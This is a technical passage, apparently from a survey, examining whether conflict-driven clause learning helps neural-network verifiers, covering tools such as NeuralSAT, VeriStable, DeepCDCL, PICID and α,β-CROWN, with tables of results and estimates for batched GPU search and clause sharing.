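Many instances need little or no search. SuperSimple, which one of the organisers entered as a baseline, tries an attack, then computes bounds once with CROWN and again with optimised slopes. It never splits a neuron, so it has no conflicts to learn from, yet it finished ninth, ahead of nnenum and three others. The instances it can solve therefore provide no evidence about whether clause learning helps.

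Finally, rankings also reflect engineering. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months, mostly with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. It combines bound propagation, MILP solving and a new branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors, and its lead over NeuralSAT could come from any of these.

### Missing comparisons

A verifier can keep or forget its clauses, and it can run with or without restarts, which makes four combinations. Duong and colleagues tested the two that keep clauses. Isac and colleagues' ACAS Xu experiment covers those two and a third, Marabou with neither clauses nor restarts. None of these studies tested a verifier that restarts and forgets its clauses. Without that test, we cannot tell how many of NeuralSAT's 20 additional problems, or how much of the speedup with trivial clauses, came from choosing the splits again after a restart.

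The experiments also leave open whether clause learning helps a solver that already computes tight bounds. Isac and colleagues gave up some of Marabou's bound tightening to get proofs, and Duong and colleagues never ran NeuralSAT without its learned clauses. BICCOS achieved modest gains on top of tight bounds, but they came from cutting planes, not clauses. The equivalent test for clauses would add them to α,β-CROWN, or remove them from NeuralSAT, and change nothing else.

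In the table below, "restricted Marabou" means Marabou without parallel search and symbolic bound tightening.

| Study | Baseline | Result with clause learning | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duong and colleagues, hard CIFAR | NeuralSAT without restarts | 58 solved instead of 38 | Restarts alone; both versions learn |
| Duong and colleagues, hard CIFAR | α,β-CROWN | 58 solved against 60 | Tuning, maturity, search method |
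| Liu and colleagues, ACAS Xu | Marabou | 47 more UNSAT, 2 more SAT | Input splits, simpler data structures |
| Liu and colleagues, MNIST | Marabou | 4 more UNSAT, 6 fewer SAT | The same changes, fewer search threads |
| Isac and colleagues, robotics, UNSAT | Restricted Marabou | 2.34 s instead of 8.29 s | SAT solver, VSIDS, restarts |
| Isac and colleagues, robotics, UNSAT | Trivial clauses | 2.34 s instead of 3.18 s | Better information for VSIDS |
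| Isac and colleagues, ACAS Xu | Restricted Marabou | 2,550 s instead of 6,551 s | SAT solver, order of splits |
| Isac and colleagues, activation patterns | Optimised Marabou | More solved in two of four scenarios; 43 times slower on UNSAT | Looser bounds in the version that learns |
| Isac and colleagues, PICID on one core | Marabou with proofs | 2.5 to 6 times faster on UNSAT | SAT solver, branching, less proof writing |

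## Whether clause learning fits parallel and GPU search

A CDCL solver handles one conflict at a time. It learns a clause from the conflict and uses that clause to decide where to search next, so each step depends on the one before. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, by contrast, keep a queue of open subproblems. They get much of their speed from bounding hundreds or thousands of these together on a GPU, which applies the same arithmetic to many inputs at once.

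### What a clause can still save in a batch

In one round of batched branch and bound, the verifier splits n subproblems from the queue and bounds the 2n results in one computation. Zhou and colleagues point out that in the standard scheme the branches share no information, so the order in which the verifier explores them doesn't affect the total time. This independence makes batching easy. A learned clause makes the order matter, because it helps only the subproblems the verifier hasn't bounded yet.

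Suppose 5,000 subproblems are waiting to be bounded. In 3,000 of them neurons a and d are both active, and these two phases contradict each other. A sequential verifier would refute one of the 3,000, learn ¬a ∨ ¬d, and close the other 2,999 by checking the clause. A verifier with batches of 1,000 might fill its first batch with such subproblems. It would then bound all 1,000 before learning the clause, which would close only the 2,000 still in the queue. With batches of 4,000, the first batch might contain all 3,000, leaving none for the clause to close.

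In the tree with neurons a, b, c and d from the section on pruning, a sequential search below "a active" needs 14 bound computations without learning and 8 with it. A GPU can do the 14 in three rounds, with 2, 4 and 8 computations. All four subproblems with a and d active are in the last round, so the clause saves no work there. The batched search does nearly twice as much arithmetic, but it finishes in three steps instead of eight.

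Batching also increases the work of extracting clauses. The 1,000 refuted subproblems in the example would all give the same clause, which the verifier needs only once. BICCOS strengthens its cuts with ordinary bound computations, which suit a GPU. Elastic filtering would be much slower because it solves a series of LPs.

A clause may remove subproblems from the queue without saving time, because a GPU takes about as long to process a small batch as a larger one until the batch is big enough to occupy it fully. If 600 subproblems are open and a clause removes 100, bounding the remaining 500 may take as long as bounding all 600. The clause saves time when the queue is longer than a batch, or when the removed subproblems would have had many descendants.

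### Backjumping and restarts with a queue

Each subproblem in the queue stores its own list of phases, and the verifier has already opened both sides of every split, so it has no latest decision to undo. Instead, it applies the clause ¬a ∨ ¬d to the whole queue, deleting every subproblem in which both neurons are active. Where one neuron is active and the other is undecided, it sets the undecided one to inactive.

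This prunes as a backjump does, but the queue keeps the decisions on b and c that a backjump would discard.

A restart discards more work in a verifier with a queue of subproblems than in a SAT solver. The SAT solver drops one path of decisions, which it can rebuild quickly. The verifier drops every open subproblem, along with all the bounds that led to it. The stored clauses preserve only part of that work, because they come from conflicts and an open subproblem hasn't produced one yet.

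### DeepCDCL: clauses that arrive late

Liu and colleagues argue that the traditional SAT framework suits neither parallel solving nor asynchronous clause learning. Their DeepCDCL keeps CDCL's single path but runs several solvers at once. Each solver thread pairs the SAT solver Z3, which applies the clauses, with Marabou, which checks the subproblems. The thread starts each loop by fetching new clauses from a shared pool and running unit propagation. If Marabou refutes the current path, the thread stores the trivial clause, puts the path in a second pool, and backtracks without waiting for an explanation.

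Separate analysis threads use elastic filtering to look for a shorter clause, which can redirect the search even if it arrives late. Suppose a search thread refutes the path "a, b, c and d active", when a being active is enough to cause the contradiction. At first the thread only flips d. If the clause ¬a arrives while the thread is still searching below a, unit propagation finds the contradiction in the next loop and the thread leaves the whole subtree. This amounts to backjumping a few loops late, after some avoidable work.

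The analysis threads process only the latest refuted path, so they may skip most of the others. Suppose ten solver threads each refute two paths per second, and ten analysis threads each take five seconds per path. The analysis threads then produce two clauses per second from 20 refuted paths, so nine paths in ten never get a short clause. Liu and colleagues don't give the actual rates. Preferring the latest path makes sense because the solvers are probably still working nearby, but an older path might have had a much shorter explanation.

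DeepCDCL ran faster than Marabou on CPU threads, but those results don't show whether its design would keep up with a GPU. If a GPU refuted thousands of paths per second, the analysis threads could process only a tiny fraction of them.

### VeriStable: one exchange per round

In *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) adapted clause learning to batches. Their tool, VeriStable, extends NeuralSAT with parallel search, neuron stabilisation and restarts, which NeuralSAT's competition entry also lists. In each round, it selects up to n open subproblems and runs unit propagation on each, using a shared set of clauses. It then bounds the subproblems that pass, splits those it can't close, and learns clauses from the conflicts. The new clauses become available when the round ends. VeriStable must also store a separate implication graph for every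 open subproblem, whereas a sequential solver needs only one.

Duong and colleagues chose rounds partly to avoid a common problem in parallel SAT solving, where some workers finish long before others and the solver has to redistribute the work. In VeriStable every subproblem advances by at most one split per round, so the work is roughly even. They also say that parallelism speeds up the sharing of learned clauses, which is true from one round to the next because a single round can produce thousands of clauses. But subproblems in the same round don't benefit from each other's conflicts, and the rounds are large (n = 4,000 in the experiments).

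VeriStable restarts when it has processed a set number of subproblems or when too many remain open. The second rule suits a search that keeps open subproblems in a queue, because the queue grows when splitting doesn't close them.

Duong and colleagues tested these features on 51 hard UNSAT robustness problems for digit classifiers, with a 900-second limit. The machine had a 64-core processor and an RTX 4090 graphics card.

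| Version | Solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 s |
| With stabilisation | 6 | 833 s |
| With parallel search | 14 | 713 s |
| Parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 s |
| Parallel search and stabilisation | 38 | 431 s |
| All three | 48 | 330 s |

Parallel search more than tripled the number of problems solved, so a clause-learning verifier would solve far fewer if it stayed sequential. The table doesn't show how much the shared clauses contributed, because every version learns them. Adding restarts solved three more problems without stabilisation and ten more with it. Restarts seemed to slow down the 23 easiest problems and speed up the other 25, which fits the idea that discarding a queue adds a lot of work but can help a search that began with bad splits.

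### PICID: no sharing between workers

For parallel runs, PICID divides a query into subqueries and puts them in a shared work queue. Each worker takes one, solves it with its own copies of CaDiCaL and Marabou, and then takes another. The workers write to a common proof file but don't exchange clauses. Isac and colleagues leave clause sharing to future work.

The table compares one core with 16 on UNSAT queries, using figures from the latest revision of the paper. The times are averages over the queries that every configuration solved.

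| Benchmark | Solved, 1 core | Solved, 16 cores | Verification | Proof checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 95 | 110 | 226.5 s → 128.3 s | 113.7 s → 287.5 s |
| Cersyve | 8 | 10 | 64.0 s → 29.7 s | 27.0 s → 27.3 s |
| SafeNLP | 246 | 263 | 18.7 s → 9.2 s | 10.5 s → 14.7 s |
| MNIST | 209 | 215 | 75.2 s → 50.4 s | 2.9 s → 7.9 s |

Sixteen cores made verification only 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast. Some of the shortfall may come from the choice of queries, since those that every configuration solved tend to be easy and leave little work to divide. (An earlier revision had the 16-core version solving fewer MNIST queries than the single-core one, so the MNIST result in particular isn't very stable.)

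The proofs took up to 2.7 times as long to check, although checking always used one thread. Isac and colleagues suspect this is because each worker contributes an independent fragment, and they expect that sharing clauses would keep workers from repeatedly deriving similar lemmas. If they are right, the workers also spend search time on this repeated work.

Sharing learned clauses requires a given Boolean variable to refer to the same neuron in every worker, which is already true because the workers don't simplify their subqueries separately. But a shared clause must also state the assumptions it depends on. If a subquery fixes a as active and its worker finds that d can't be active, the worker should send the others ¬a ∨ ¬d. Sending only ¬d could eliminate a real counterexample in which a is inactive. SAT solvers usually avoid this by treating assumptions as decisions, so that the relevant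 ones appear in the learned clause. Subqueries created by splitting the input region are harder to handle, because phase literals can't express the limits on the inputs.

### How parallel SAT solvers share clauses

The same choice arose much earlier in parallel SAT solving. Some solvers divide the formula into subproblems, as PICID does. Others run a portfolio, in which every worker tries to solve the whole formula with a different strategy or random seed. A portfolio that doesn't share learned clauses is only as fast as its fastest worker. Sharing lets workers build on each other's clauses, which is especially useful on unsatisfiable formulas, where they can assemble a refutation together. The gain varies widely, but on some formulas the speedup exceeds the number of cores.

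These solvers share only some of their learned clauses, because each worker may learn thousands per second and every imported clause slows down unit propagation. ManySAT, an early portfolio solver, shared clauses of at most eight literals, and Plingeling at first shared only single literals. Later solvers often filter by literal block distance (LBD), the number of different decision levels among a clause's literals. Clauses with a low LBD tend to be useful for propagation, and even a long clause can have one if most of its literals were assigned at the same level.

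Neither filter suits ReLU verification well. The clauses NeuralSAT learned in its 2023 experiments averaged 16 literals, so ManySAT's limit would reject a clause of average length. When a clause consists only of decisions, each literal has its own decision level, so the LBD equals the length and adds no information. A sequential verifier has less need for a filter because it finds conflicts much more slowly than a SAT solver, but a batched verifier may need one. If VeriStable closed half of each batch of 4,000, it would learn about 200,000 clauses in 100 rounds, and its published algorithm has no step for deleting them.

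Incremental Marabou, by Elsaleh and colleagues, has a simple filter of this kind. Before storing a conflict, it checks whether the same query has already produced one that uses a subset of its phases. If so, it discards the new conflict as redundant. It doesn't remove longer conflicts when a shorter one arrives later.

### Clause checks on a CPU and bounds on a GPU

None of these papers times a clause check against a batched GPU bound, so any comparison has to rely on rough estimates.

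Results from Zhou and colleagues give an order of magnitude for the time needed to bound each subproblem. Without cuts, α,β-CROWN averaged 5.17 seconds and about 63,800 subproblems on the small CIFAR network CNN-A-Adv, or roughly 0.08 milliseconds per subproblem. The two averages may cover different instances, so the true figure could be several times higher. On tinyimagenet-2024, which has much larger networks, it took 28.88 seconds for 907 subproblems, or about 32 milliseconds each, though part of that time was spent on setup before the first split.

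An optimised SAT solver typically assigns at least a million literals per second by unit propagation. At that speed, checking a subproblem with 40 fixed phases takes about 0.04 milliseconds. A sequential solver would take less time, because it processes only the phases that changed since the previous step. A solver that takes subproblems from a queue may have to replay the whole list each time, because they can come from anywhere in the tree. Elsaleh and colleagues' algorithm passes all the fixed phases to CaDiCaL at every node.

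On the large networks, a clause check takes about 1/800 as long as a bound computation, so it is worth doing even if it rarely succeeds. On the small network, it takes about half as long. If one CPU core did all the checks while the GPU waited, the clauses would have to remove about half of the subproblems to save as much time as the checks take, ignoring any descendants those subproblems would have had. Spreading the checks over 16 cores would lower this to about 3%. VeriStable's checks could be much slower than these estimates because it is written in Python.

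The saving also depends on when the verifier checks the clauses. VeriStable checks them before computing bounds, so a subproblem that fails the check never reaches the GPU. Elsaleh and colleagues check them afterwards, so a clause saves only the work on the subproblems below the current one. But their check can use phases fixed by the new bounds, so it can apply clauses that an earlier check would miss.

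A verifier could also run the check on the GPU. It would store each conflict as a row of numbers, with 1 for each neuron the conflict requires to be active, −1 for each neuron it requires to be inactive, and 0 for the rest. It would store each subproblem the same way, with 0 for open neurons. The dot product of the two rows is the number of phases that agree minus the number that disagree. For a conflict with k phases, a dot product of k means that all of them agree, so the verifier can close the subproblem. A dot product of k − 1 means that one phase is still open and the others agree, so the open neuron must take the opposite phase to the one in the conflict.

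One matrix multiplication does this for every conflict and every subproblem in the batch. With 10,000 conflicts, 4,000 subproblems and 1,000 unstable neurons, it needs 40 billion multiplications, which a fast GPU can perform in a few milliseconds, or about a microsecond per subproblem. The verifier would have to repeat the matrix multiplication whenever a newly fixed phase might trigger another clause. The rows are also the coefficients of the BICCOS cuts, which all subproblems already share. None of the papers on the verifiers discussed here describes checking clauses this way.
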